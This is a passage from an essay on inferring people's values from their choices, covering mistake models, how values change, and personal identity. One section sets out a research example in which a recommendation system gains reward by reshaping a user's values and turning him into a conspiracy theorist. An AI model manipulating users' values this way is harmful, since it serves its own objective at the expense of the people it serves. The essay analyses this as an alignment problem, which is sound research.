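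In a common kind of simplicity prior, each extra bit of length halves an explanation's probability, so one that is only 20 bits longer is about a million times less likely. If the right explanation were the simplest, it might be far more probable than the one based on habits.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the correct account of people's values and irrationality is not the simplest one that fits their behaviour. An accurate account of human irrationality would need a huge amount of detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, between cultures and within them, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Many people have tried to find a simple method for working out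 people's values from their behaviour, but nobody has succeeded.

This part of the argument is less convincing. It shows that the right explanation is complicated, but Ruth's behaviour is complicated too. If her behaviour comes from pursuing certain wants imperfectly, the shortest way to describe it may be to describe those wants and imperfections. But the right explanation also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes, and that may take extra information. Even if simplicity ruled out the habits, it would do little to rule out the opposite values, because an instruction to choose the lowest score is about as short as one to choose the highest.

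### Whether data on more people help

Suppose 60% of a very large workforce choose a pay rise over more free time, and every worker has the same probability of choosing the option she wants less. The share who prefer the pay rise then depends on this error rate.

| Error rate | Share who really prefer the pay |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 40% | 100% |
| 60% | 0% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 100% | 40% |

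A sample of 100 workers would typically give a figure within about 5 percentage points of the true 60%, and a sample of 10,000 would be within about half a point. But neither sample would help the observer choose between the rows of the table. If he knows nothing about how the workers plan, observing a million people would leave as much ambiguity as observing Ruth alone.

Observing more people does help if they all plan in the same way and the observer sees each of them choose more than once. Suppose 44% of the workers take the pay in both of two weeks, and that an error in one week doesn't make an error in the other more likely. Then only two rows fit. Either the error rate is 20% and 67% prefer the pay, or it is 80% and 33% do. If the observer also assumes that people choose what they want more often than not, he can conclude that 67% prefer the pay. He could have learned very little about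 the error rate from one worker's two choices.

But the same data fit a workforce in which everyone prefers the pay and a third of the workers choose against that preference 80% of the time. Data from more workers over more weeks would not rule this out. Repeated choices also would not reveal a mistake that everyone makes consistently. If all the workers underestimated how much they would enjoy free time, they would seem to have a steady preference for pay.

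*Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) gives conditions under which choice data can reveal what share of a population belongs to each behavioural type. With three choices per person, an analyst can generally also learn how often each type chooses each option. In one example, the options have a single ranking from best to worst, and the types differ in how completely they can rank them. The analyst then learns how people fall short of a ranking, which is easier than learning both the ranking and the shortcomings.

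An observer could also measure people's planning separately, using tasks where he knows what they want. If workers who earn a prize for each correct answer choose wrongly 20% of the time, he might assume that they make mistakes equally often when choosing between pay and free time. But they might be more or less careful with those choices than with the tasks.

### Assumptions about mistakes

Shah uses the term "mistake model" for an account of how people fall short of their values. In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, he accepts that nobody can learn both the mistake model and the values without further assumptions, but he suggests that fairly weak assumptions might lead to values that are good enough.

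Hyperbolic discounting, where people give the future less weight than seems rational, is a common example of a mistake, and Shah gave it in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2020). Suppose a woman divides the value of any reward by one plus the number of days she has to wait. She can have a reward worth 10 points in 30 days or one worth 15 points in 31 days. Today they are worth 10/31 and 15/32 to her, so she plans to wait for the 15-point reward. On day 30 they are worth 10 and 7.5, so she takes the 10-point reward.

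An observer who knew her rule could learn her values from this inconsistency. She becomes indifferent one day before the smaller reward is due, when both rewards are worth 5 points to her. He could work out from that timing that the larger reward is worth one and a half times as much as the smaller one. If he assumed she was perfectly rational, he would have to conclude that her values had changed.

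An observer who knows that someone is impatient would still have to decide whether her impatience is a mistake. The AI researcher Owain Evans, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, gives the example of someone who has promised to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute invitation to a party. Going to the party could be the result of a bias, or the person might value living for the moment.

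Shah thinks people are too complicated for any specific model of their mistakes to be completely right. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that a machine has to understand people's biases to pursue their goals better than they can, and that this seems very hard even with unlimited data. A less demanding approach is to assume only that people are close to rational and learn the details of their mistakes from the data. That assumption would rule out the possibility that Ruth always chooses what she wants least, but not necessarily the possibility that she underestimates how much she will enjoy her free time.

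### Learning mistakes and values together

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and machine learning researchers infer what people want from their choices over time. Both fields assume that people maximize expected reward. This assumption can work well. Researchers used 110 million trips on Google Maps to estimate which routes travellers prefer, and improved the overall quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24%. However, travellers usually have a clear goal and are fairly good at reaching it, so this result is weak evidence that the same method would work for a choice between pay and free time.

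Even perfectly rational behaviour leaves some ambiguity about rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem that different rewards can lead to the same choices when people plan optimally in a known way. Suppose Ruth gets ten extra points for starting a month rested, but loses ten points, discounted for the delay, whenever her choices leave her rested for the next month. The gains and losses cancel out over time, so she makes the same choices as before. Armstrong and Mindermann note that observing perfectly rational people in enough different environments can resolve this kind of ambiguity. Such observations can't resolve the ambiguity that comes from not knowing how people plan.

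Random errors in people's choices create a similar problem. In *Who is More Bayesian* (2025), subjects choose between two cages and earn a reward for the correct answer. Their choices depend only on how large the reward is relative to the noise in their decisions, so someone who cares a lot but chooses carelessly looks the same as someone who cares a little and chooses carefully. The study assumes the size of the reward is known, which is reasonable for a cash prize, but nobody knows in advance how much an hour of free time matters to Ruth.

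*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences together with several kinds of error, including random lapses, a tendency to repeat earlier actions and planning only one step ahead. The method starts with priors for preferences and errors and updates them together. If a preference and an error could each explain the same choices, the estimates remain uncertain between them. The method still assumes a particular rule for how preferences and errors combine to produce choices.

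*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) models people whose choices come from both deliberation and intuition. If the model is correct, an analyst can work out its parameters from choices between two options and among three. But according to the paper, the intuitive way to read such data can lead to exactly the wrong conclusion. To see how a person's usual choice could mislead, suppose that when Ruth deliberates, which is 30% of the time, she always takes the free hours. The rest of the time she follows her intuition and takes the pay in 90% of those cases. She therefore takes the pay 63% of the time overall, even though she never chooses it after deliberating.

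*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies people who misperceive the results of their choices. Suppose that when a manager chooses a four-day week for a month, the month goes well 60% of the time, but she mistakes half of the bad months for good ones. She then sees good results 80% of the time. An observer who sees only her choices, however many, can't distinguish her from an unbiased manager whose four-day weeks really go well 80% of the time, provided the two have the same prior and choose in the same way.

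Biechy and colleagues found that an observer can detect confirmation bias better by interfering than by only watching. In their model of the bias, the more confident someone is in an option, the more likely she is to overlook its failures. If the observer makes a long series of months go badly, an unbiased manager will give up the four-day week, while a biased manager who started out confident enough will probably continue. The observer can calculate how many bad months it takes to reach a given accuracy.

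This test works only if the manager's bias has the assumed form and the observer knows what she believed at the start. It fails for a manager who overlooks some good months but recognizes every bad one, because she would respond to the forced failures as an unbiased manager would. The test could also be costly for the firm. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether observation alone could ever reveal confirmation bias.

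### What people say and how they think

Ruth could tell the observer that she wants the pay. But speaking is also behaviour, and a planner that made her choose the opposite of what she wanted could make her say the opposite too. Shah suggests adding the assumption that people's words and actions should mostly agree, or that lying about values is similar to lying about facts. Under the second assumption, if Ruth answered truthfully about her savings and working hours, the observer would have some reason to believe what she said about her wants. She could still be sincerely wrong about how much she would enjoy free time.

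An observer could also look at how people reach their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but he has been betting confidently, and she calls. She might want to win money and have concluded from the cards that she probably will. Or she might want Bob to win, because she is attracted to him and hopes to flatter him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, the observer could read her code to see whether she had used the cards or Bob's behaviour.

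He would have to be sure that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represented her chance of winning, and the variables in a brain aren't labelled. In a discussion of one of Armstrong's posts, Steven Byrnes guessed that Armstrong would consider even a perfect model of the brain unhelpful without a way to translate its states into beliefs, preferences and biases. An observer could also watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards. If she always folded when she was sure of winning, most people would conclude that she wanted Bob to win, but they would be assuming that she was reasonably good at getting what she wanted.

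### Human psychology as a prior

People judge what others want all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about values and rationality that they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions and suggest that researchers look for a minimal set to give to a machine.

Shah suggests that these assumptions might be an inborn prior. A commenter on his post proposes that we understand others by simulating them with our own, similar brains, which could explain why we find it harder to infer the goals of people whose brains work very differently. An observer with this kind of prior would give almost no probability to Ruth always choosing what she wants least. He would be less reliable at judging mistakes that he also makes. If he too underestimated how much he would enjoy free time, he might think Ruth's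 choices were sensible.

Another commenter doubted there was any difference between a business owner who tries to maximize profit and one who wants to lose money but always does the opposite of what he wants. If nothing in the owner's feelings, thoughts or behaviour distinguishes the two descriptions, it is hard to see what would make the second one true. This is a good reply to the most extreme version of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. It works less well for Ruth, because two people who make the same choices can still differ in whether more free time would make them happier.

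### Inferring some values from others

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that an observer can also learn about people's values from their other values. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, wouldn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. He has never seen the cousin react to a scorpion, but has good reason to think that the cousin values his health.

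In his formula, an outcome's value to a person is how much she wants it for its own sake plus the difference she expects it to make to other things she values. Suppose Miriam gives flu a value of −100 and thinks a vaccination would reduce her chance of catching it from 20% to 5%. If she doesn't care about vaccination for its own sake, it should be worth 15 points to her. An observer who knew how she felt about flu could predict that she would get vaccinated, or could infer that she wanted to avoid flu from seeing her get vaccinated.

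de Font-Reaulx's main aim is to predict values that people have never had a chance to show, and he assumes that people pursue their goals in a roughly rational way. His method therefore can't prove that they do. A Miriam who wanted to catch flu but always acted against her own wishes would also get vaccinated.

The connections between values are more useful for choosing between plausible explanations. Suppose Ruth says she wants the pay rise to cover her daughter's university fees. If that is her only reason, she should become less interested in extra pay once she has paid the fees. If she keeps choosing the pay, that is some evidence that she acts out of habit or wants the money for another reason.

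## Whether values change in ways that can be learned

If Ruth loses interest in extra pay after paying her daughter's university fees, her ultimate goals may not have changed. But if she comes to care less about money as she gets older, an observer who learned her values ten years ago will misjudge her now. The third premise of the 2018 conjecture allows for such changes, as long as an observer can understand them.

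### A rule for change

In the sense that the conjecture needs, an observer understands change if he knows a rule that gives the probability of each set of later values from a person's earlier values and experiences. The earlier example of the new parents contained such a rule. Taking parents and non-parents together, workers who care most about pay have a 10% chance of turning to free time over ten years, and the others have a 5% chance of turning to pay. If *p* is the share who care most about pay now, the share in ten years will be

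0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.05 + 0.85*p*

A firm that starts at 60% falls to 56% after ten years and about 53% after twenty, while one that starts at 20% rises to 22% and then about 24%. Both approach 33%, where equal numbers change in each direction. An observer who was wrong about the original shares could therefore still predict the distant future well. Reconstructing the past is harder, because a one-point error in today's share becomes an error of about 1.2 points in the estimate for ten years ago and about five points for a century ago.

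The rule works for a whole firm because chance differences between workers average out. If each of 10,000 workers independently has a 10% chance of changing, the number who change will almost always be between 900 and 1,100. But a recession might raise everyone's chance to 20%, and a larger workforce would not average that out. The observer would then need a new survey, and if such events happened more often than he could run surveys, his figures would always be out of date.

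Values can be hard to predict even when the rule by which they change is known. Kemp, Hongler and Gallay (2023), in *Stochastic Pairwise Preference Convergence in Bayesian Agents*, modelled two agents who watch each other's behaviour and adjust their own preferences to match. Each agent has a learning time, which measures how strongly its preferences resist new evidence. Suppose Ruth and Sam followed this rule, starting from scores of 0.5 and 3 points for a free hour. With equal learning times, both would end at 1.75. If Ruth's learning time were twice Sam's, both would end at about 1.5. When behaviour also fluctuates at random, the agents' preferences still converge, but the final value depends partly on chance. An observer could then predict that Ruth and Sam would end with the same score, but not what that score would be.

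### Changed tastes or changed circumstances

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker assumed that tastes are stable and much the same for everyone, and explained changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes and skills. For example, people who listen to a lot of music often come to want more, which looks like a new taste. Stigler and Becker suggested that listening builds a skill, so that each hour gives more enjoyment, while the underlying taste for that enjoyment stays the same.

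Ruth might change in this way if she took up gardening. Say she gives half a point to each unit of enjoyment, and at first gets one unit from a free hour. After a few years of practice she gets four, so a free hour is worth 2 points to her and she prefers three free hours to a 5% pay rise. An observer who thought instead that Ruth now cares four times as much about free time would predict the same choice.

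Ruth's earlier choices might show which of them is right. If her tastes are fixed and she expects to become a better gardener, she has a reason to take time off now, even if she has to give something up, because practice will make her later free hours more enjoyable. If gardening would change what she cares about, her present values give her no such reason. But the observer would have to know what she expected.

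Under Stigler and Becker's proposal, an observer has only one set of tastes to learn but must also work out what skills and habits each person has built up. Stigler and Becker objected that economists can explain any behaviour after the fact by appealing to changed tastes, but economists can also do this by appealing to skills that nobody has measured.

### What two surveys leave open

Suppose two surveys, taken ten years apart, both find that half of a workforce cares most about pay. It's possible that nobody changed or that everyone did. If the share instead falls from 60% to 56%, at least 4% of the workers must have changed, but as many as 84% could have. In the example of the new parents, the true figure was 8%.

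An observer with data on several populations can sometimes do better. If he assumes that the firm that went from 60% to 56% and the firm that went from 20% to 22% follow the same rule, he can work out that rule. The gap between the firms shrank from 40 points to 34, so each point of difference at the start leaves 0.85 of a point ten years later, and he can then calculate the rest of the formula. But if parenthood affected workers at the two firms differently, he would get the wrong rates, and he could not detect the error from the two pairs of figures.

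Interviewing the same people twice avoids that assumption and shows how many of them changed their answers. However, some may have misunderstood the question or been in an unusual mood, and two interviews can't separate such errors from real changes.

### What a third interview adds

In the early 1980s, the economist James Heckman drew a distinction that helps to explain why a third interview is useful. People who have been unemployed are more likely than others to be unemployed later. This may be because they differ from other people in some lasting way that researchers haven't measured, which Heckman called heterogeneity, or because unemployment itself harmed their prospects, which he called state dependence.

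The same problem arises when workers choose each week between an hour's pay and an hour off. In one workforce, half the workers take the pay 80% of the time and the other half take it 20% of the time. In another, everyone chooses at random in the first week and after that repeats the previous week's choice 68% of the time.

| | Lasting differences | Habit |
|---|---|---|
| Share who take the pay in week 1 | 50% | 50% |
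| Share who repeat their choice in week 2 | 68% | 68% |
| Of those who switch in week 2, share who keep the new choice in week 3 | 50% | 68% |

The two workforces look identical for two weeks. In the first workforce, the order of a worker's choices carries no information. Someone who switches is as likely to have moved away from her usual choice as back to it, so half of those who switch keep the new choice. In the second, a switch changes what the worker is likely to do next. An experimenter could also tell the workforces apart by giving randomly chosen workers a compulsory hour off and seeing whether it affected their later choices.

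Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, applied similar reasoning to people's attitudes. They compared two models:

- active updating, in which each answer starts from the previous one, so changes carry forward (*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ);
- settled dispositions, in which each answer is a fixed personal baseline plus a temporary disturbance (*y*ₜ = *U* + *v*ₜ).

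Under active updating, a person's second answer best predicts the third and the first adds no further information, whereas under settled dispositions the first two answers predict the third equally well.

Kiley and Vaisey tested 183 items from the General Social Survey, which interviewed panels of American adults three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. They measured how much weight to give the second answer, relative to the first, when predicting the third. A weight of 0.5 fits settled dispositions, and one near 1 fits active updating. Most items had weights between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 items showed no evidence of updating.

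Between the first and second interviews, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer on whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. If all these changes had been temporary, about half of the 257, or 129 people, would have kept the new answer in the third interview by chance, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed evidence of lasting change. The number who changed for good could be about twice that. If it were 37, and the other 220 had switched temporarily, half of the 220 would have kept the new answer by chance, and the total would also be 147. Lasting change would still be under 2% in two years.

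Some items showed much more updating, including all six about gay rights, at a time when leading politicians were changing their positions. People who started going to church or to bars also tended to continue, perhaps because they made friends there. Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest weight, but mainly because the president changed between two of the interviews, so people could have changed their answers without changing what they wanted from a president.

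In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) used a different statistical method on the same items, treating each panel separately. The results favoured settled dispositions in 71% of 536 combinations of item and panel, favoured active updating in 16%, and were inconclusive in the rest. They favoured updating in every panel for only three items: reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun at home.

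Both studies cover only four years of each person's life. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used six long-running panels and challenged the view that lasting change is rare after people's early years. He pointed to growing evidence that attitudes and values change after major life transitions. Rare changes can add up over a lifetime, which helps reconcile these findings. If 1% of people made a lasting change every two years, about 18% would have done so after forty years. An observer would then risk little by using last year's survey, but much more by using one from forty years ago.

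A lack of updating also doesn't prove that people have settled values. Measurement error makes answers appear to return to a baseline, and someone who changes her mind for good reasons twice in four years looks the same as someone who answers carelessly. Kiley and Vaisey's method misses changes that move everyone's answers in the same direction by the same amount.

### Age, period and cohort

A population's values can change because people change as they get older, because people change with the times, or because generations with different values replace one another, even if no individual changes. Researchers call these age, period and cohort effects, where a cohort is everyone born in the same year or span of years. The next table gives the share of workers who care most about free time in two imaginary surveys.

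| Survey | Workers aged 30 | Workers aged 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 50% | 40% |
| 2020 | 60% | 50% |

Two explanations fit all four figures exactly. One is that nobody changes, but the share who favor free time is half a point higher for each birth year than for the one before. The other is that generations don't differ, but the share falls by half a point with each year of age and rises by half a point with each calendar year. Interviewing the same people twice wouldn't show which is right, because both explanations imply that the share among people born in 1970 was 50% in each survey.

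This happens because a person's birth year is the survey year minus her age:

cohort = period − age

For any number *k*, adding *k* points for each year of age, subtracting *k* for each calendar year and adding *k* for each birth year changes the prediction by *k* × (age − calendar year + birth year), which is always zero. So no amount of data can separate steady trends across age, calendar year and birth year without a further assumption. But researchers could detect a sudden change, for example if support for shorter hours jumped among people of every age in 2009.

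If the times stopped changing in 2020, the two explanations would lead to different predictions. If the differences are between generations, 60% of the workers who were 30 in 2020 would still care most about free time in 2040. If ageing and the times caused the differences, the share would fall to 50%.

Researchers have to make an assumption to separate the effects of age, period and cohort. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) studied how personality changes with age in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, using eight panels with 166,971 participants. They assumed that age causes continuous change, while periods and cohorts cause separate ups and downs. This is reasonable if generations don't differ in a steady direction, but if they do, the estimated effect of ageing could include some of that difference.

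The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people largely keep the priorities they formed when young, so growing prosperity changes a society mainly through cohort effects, as generations who grew up in comfort replace those who grew up in hardship. For example, if 60% of workers care most about pay, 3% of the workforce leaves at random each year, and 45% of the replacements care most about pay, the share would fall to 56% in ten years even if no one's priorities changed. An observer who knew the values of people about to start work could predict this well, but he couldn't survey generations not yet born.

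Kiley and Vaisey's results support Inglehart on many questions about gender, race and civil liberties, where people seem to have settled views by age 18. On some other questions, the evidence of updating disappears after age 30. Public opinion shifted considerably on both gay marriage and legalizing marijuana. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that many individuals changed their minds about gay marriage, while opinion on marijuana changed mainly because younger generations replaced older ones. The conclusion about marijuana is less certain, because their method would not detect a shift that moved people of all ages equally.

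### Whether one rule fits every country

Even a rule that worked well in one country might fail elsewhere. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed surveys of 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They compared countries' average answers to 40 questions about values. The averages moved apart on 27 of the questions, most on those about tolerance and personal freedom. The standard deviation between countries' average answers on whether homosexuality is acceptable rose by 141%.

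When the surveys first reached Australia and Pakistan, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in children. In the most recent surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. A theory that all countries are moving in the same direction at different speeds can't explain these opposite changes.

Canada and Hong Kong show why it is hard to base a rule on wealth. Income per person roughly doubled in both between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, the acceptability of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. An observer who had learned from Canada that this much growth adds 0.25 would have predicted 0.54 for Hong Kong. Jackson and Medvedev note that other events, such as Hong Kong's transfer from British to Chinese rule in 1997, may also have affected values. The observer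 might therefore need a rule that includes a country's history, but few countries have histories similar enough for the observer to estimate one.

The psychological review *Cultures and Persons* reports a more uniform pattern from an analysis by Christian Welzel. Emancipative values, which favour individual freedom over obedience, rose in almost all the nations he sampled, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. Such differences in speed can widen the gaps between countries even if they all move in the same direction. But Welzel filled gaps in the early data by extending later trends backwards, which could make change look more regular than it was. Jackson and Medvedev, however, found that these values were stable on average in Asia and Africa.

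Jackson and Medvedev's evidence comes from surveys that interviewed different people each time, so it can't show how individuals changed. The divergence between countries has slowed, and was clearest in the first five of the seven survey rounds. Neighbouring countries have become more alike, so an observer might do better with a separate rule for each region. Within countries, Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend towards more or less disagreement.

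### Whether people can foresee their own changes

An observer could ask people how they expect to change instead of estimating a rule. For *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) questioned more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. People of all ages believed they had changed a lot in the past ten years but would change relatively little in the next ten. They were also willing to pay too much for future chances to enjoy what they currently liked.

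Live Science's *You May Not Recognize Yourself in 10 Years* explains that the researchers compared the forecasts of 18-year-olds with the recollections of 28-year-olds, and so on for each age. If 28-year-olds remember changing more than 18-year-olds expect to, the 18-year-olds may be underestimating how much they will change, or the 28-year-olds may be exaggerating how much they did. Jarrett (2013), in *“The end of history illusion” illusion*, raised the second possibility as a criticism and would have preferred data on how much people actually changed. Exaggerated memories are a real possibility, because attitudes proved mostly settled in the panels.

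*Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* compares British and Chinese participants. The British participants recalled an average change in their values of 1.61 over the past decade and expected 1.09 over the next. The Chinese participants recalled 1.18 and expected 1.10. The two groups predicted almost the same amount of change, so they differed mainly in how much they remembered. This suggests that the illusion may involve how people remember past change as much as how they predict future change, though it doesn't show which group's memories were more accurate.

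People may also have good reasons to expect less change than in the past. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 said they had become more open and extraverted but didn't expect to keep doing so. This roughly matches earlier findings that openness rises until adolescence and then levels off.

Wright and colleagues asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90, and compared their answers with the panel data. The participants thought personality traits change less than nearly all the others, such as health and income. In the data, though, traits changed about as much as many of the others, and often more. This is better evidence that people underestimate change, but it concerns beliefs about people's personalities in general rather than forecasts of one's own values. An observer could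 reasonably ask people what they value now, but should rely on records of similar people to estimate how much those values will change.

### When the observer changes what he measures

Surveys can change the people who answer them. Kiley and Vaisey point out that someone might form a lasting opinion because an interviewer asked for one, or repeat an old answer to seem consistent. A machine that learns what people want and then acts on it could affect them far more.

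*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual model of a machine's decisions to include this influence. Its rule gives the probability of a person's next values from her present values, her situation and what the machine does. The rule therefore has the same form as the one for the new parents, except that the machine now chooses some of the experiences.

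In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone. Bob would score seeing this material at −100 with his original values and at 100 as a conspiracy theorist. Suppose each action is scored by the values Bob has at the time, and leaving him alone scores zero. The machine's total is −100 after it shows him the material once, zero after the second time and positive from the third time onwards, so its best plan over three or more steps is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. They argue that recommendation systems built to maximize clicks over time have a similar incentive.

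Knowing the rule perfectly would not remove the problem, because the machine can influence Bob in this way only if it predicts his response accurately. Its designers also have to decide whose scores should count, and Carroll and colleagues compared eight possibilities.

| Scores that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person gives at each moment | The machine may make people easier to satisfy |
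| Those the person gives at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those the person would give at the start | The machine may lock in old values |
| Those the person would give at each moment without the machine's influence | The machine can't help people improve their values, and may still influence them |
| Those the person gives at each moment, if the machine must leave the course of her values unchanged | The machine may be able to do very little |
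| Those the person gives now, ignoring the future | Quick forms of influence, such as clickbait, may still pay |
| Those from one set of values that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose the set, and pursuing it may still change the person |
| Those from every set of values the person could have, if none of them may rate the result worse than inaction | Inaction may be the only choice left |

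A machine that uses a person's original values can still have a reason to change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. A machine that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even after he came to hate it.

Carroll and colleagues define a machine's influence by comparing what happens to people's values with what would have happened if the machine had done nothing. An observer can measure the values people have now, but not the values they would have had without the machine. A firm that uses surveys to design its jobs could have the same problem. If workers come to want whatever their jobs offer, an estimate that 30% care most about pay might come true, and so might an estimate of 70%. The firm's predictions could be accurate every year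 without revealing what its workers would otherwise have valued.

If workers only partly adapt, the firm may be able to account for its own effect on them. Suppose the share of workers who care most about pay next year will be 20 percentage points plus 0.6 times the firm's estimate of that share. Only an estimate of 50% would then come true, but a firm that knew this formula could predict the result of any estimate. It could learn the formula by designing jobs around different estimates in different offices, assigned at random, and leaving some offices unchanged. The comparison would be less reliable if workers in different offices influenced each other. If everyone already used the same system, there would be no unaffected group for comparison.

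## Whether a person with new values is still the same person

An observer who could predict exactly how Ruth's values will change would still have to decide whether to serve the values she has at 30 or those she will have at 60. A commenter raised this difficulty in the 2018 discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*. Shah had assumed that a machine could get unlimited data about people, including how someone would behave in a simulated world with false memories of her life. The commenter objected that someone with different experiences would be a different person with different values, so no single utility function would fit the results of all the simulations. If Ruth would value a free hour at 0.2 points after a poor childhood and at 4 after a wealthy one, both results could be accurate, but their average of 2.1 would not match how either version of her values the hour.

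### Three claims in the objection

The objection combines three claims:

- people's values change with their experiences;
- when someone's values change enough, that person ceases to exist and another takes her place;
- no stage of a life has the authority to decide for the others.

The panel surveys support the claim that values change, though lasting change seems to be slow for most attitudes. The stronger claim, that the person ceases to exist when her values change, matters little to an observer trying to learn those values. Whether Ruth at 30 and Ruth at 60 are the same person or two different people, the observer has two sets of values to learn and learns them from the same choices.

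A change of values doesn't always cause a conflict. If Ruth wants money at 30 and time at 60, she may be able to have each when she wants it, and a single utility function could describe her by giving free hours a higher score at later dates. A conflict arises when her preferences at the two ages differ over the same outcome. At 30 she may want to spend her whole salary, while at 60 she will wish she had saved for an early retirement. A utility function that ranks whole lives has to favour one set of preferences or balance the two, and if neither has authority over the other, it is unclear how to balance them.

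In the discussion, Shah described inconsistent values and values that change with experience as two descriptions of the same problem. They are the same problem for a machine that needs one function to maximize, but someone who only wants to know what people value can accurately record a person's values at each stage without combining them.

### Identity by degrees

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, makes the best-known case that a change of values can replace one person with another. He thought most people assume that any future person must be either them or someone else, with nothing in between. On the view he preferred, a person's survival is more like a nation's. Once historians have described exactly how the Norman Conquest changed England's people and government, there is no further fact about whether the same nation survived.

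According to Parfit, psychological connections are what matters in a person's survival. Examples are remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention and keeping a character trait. These connections vary in number and strength. A man who can't remember a certain day 20 years ago has no direct memory connection to it, but he may still be linked to it by a chain of memories if on every day since then he remembered the day before. When the direct connections are weak, Parfit thinks it can be reasonable to speak of an earlier self and a later self, much as historians speak of medieval and post-imperial England.

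His main example is a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to let him revoke the document.

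People can usually release others from promises made to them. One exception is when their judgement is clouded, as when a smoker begs for the cigarettes he asked a friend to withhold. But the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly. Parfit suggests that if his wife is still bound, it is because she made her promise to the young man, and the person trying to release her is only his later self.

Parfit claims only that his view of identity makes this conclusion more plausible. Our reaction to the story may also depend on whose ideals we like. Suppose a young conservative made his wife promise never to let him give his land away, and he later became a socialist. Someone who thinks this wife may break her promise, but the wife in Parfit's story may not, is probably judging what should happen to the land rather than whether the husband is still the same person.

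### Unity through agency

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard replied in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989) that people have practical reasons to regard themselves as one person over time, even if Parfit is right that no deeper fact makes them so. A person has only one body to act with. When surgeons cut the connection between the halves of a patient's brain, neither half can get anything done unless the two cooperate. One such patient tried to hug his wife with one arm while his other arm pushed her back.

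Cooperation over time matters for a similar reason, since careers, friendships and family life take years, and someone who commits herself to them is already identifying with her future. Korsgaard writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." Parfit compared a person to a nation, but Korsgaard prefers the comparison with a state, which citizens create by adopting a way to settle conflicts and plan together.

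Korsgaard thinks people can change drastically without becoming someone else, provided they bring about the change themselves. Philosophers often imagine a surgeon who alters a patient's character, and she thinks the patient's identity seems threatened in these stories partly because the change comes from outside. If the Russian reconsidered his socialism and decided he had been wrong, he would still be the same agent and could presumably release his wife from her promise. If his ideals simply wore away, it is less clear whether he would be the same agent. Korsgaard leaves similar cases open, such as that of someone transformed by a tragedy.

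Anomaly (2008) argues in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* that Kantian replies of this kind fail. One difficulty is that the young Russian does have a plan for his whole life, but in it he treats his later self as an opponent. Sharing a life gives his younger and later selves a reason to settle their disagreement, but it doesn't determine the terms. Citizens of a state face the same problem until they agree on how to count votes.

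### Choosing for a self with other values

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes a person's values (Pettigrew 2022, *Nudging for changing selves*). Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that such experiences raise a problem for nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. According to one test, a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects would judge it so. But if the nudge leads them into a transformative experience, they may approve of it afterwards only because their values have changed.

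Deferring to the later self can also fail to give an answer, because the later self may regret whichever option is chosen. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards, so she would think the book poor and wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them and wish she had written it.

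Pettigrew proposes that people should choose by taking a weighted average of the utilities, but not the beliefs, of their past, present and future selves. Someone who chooses for a group can use her own best-informed beliefs, because everyone in the group wants accurate ones, but the others could complain if she considered only what she wants.

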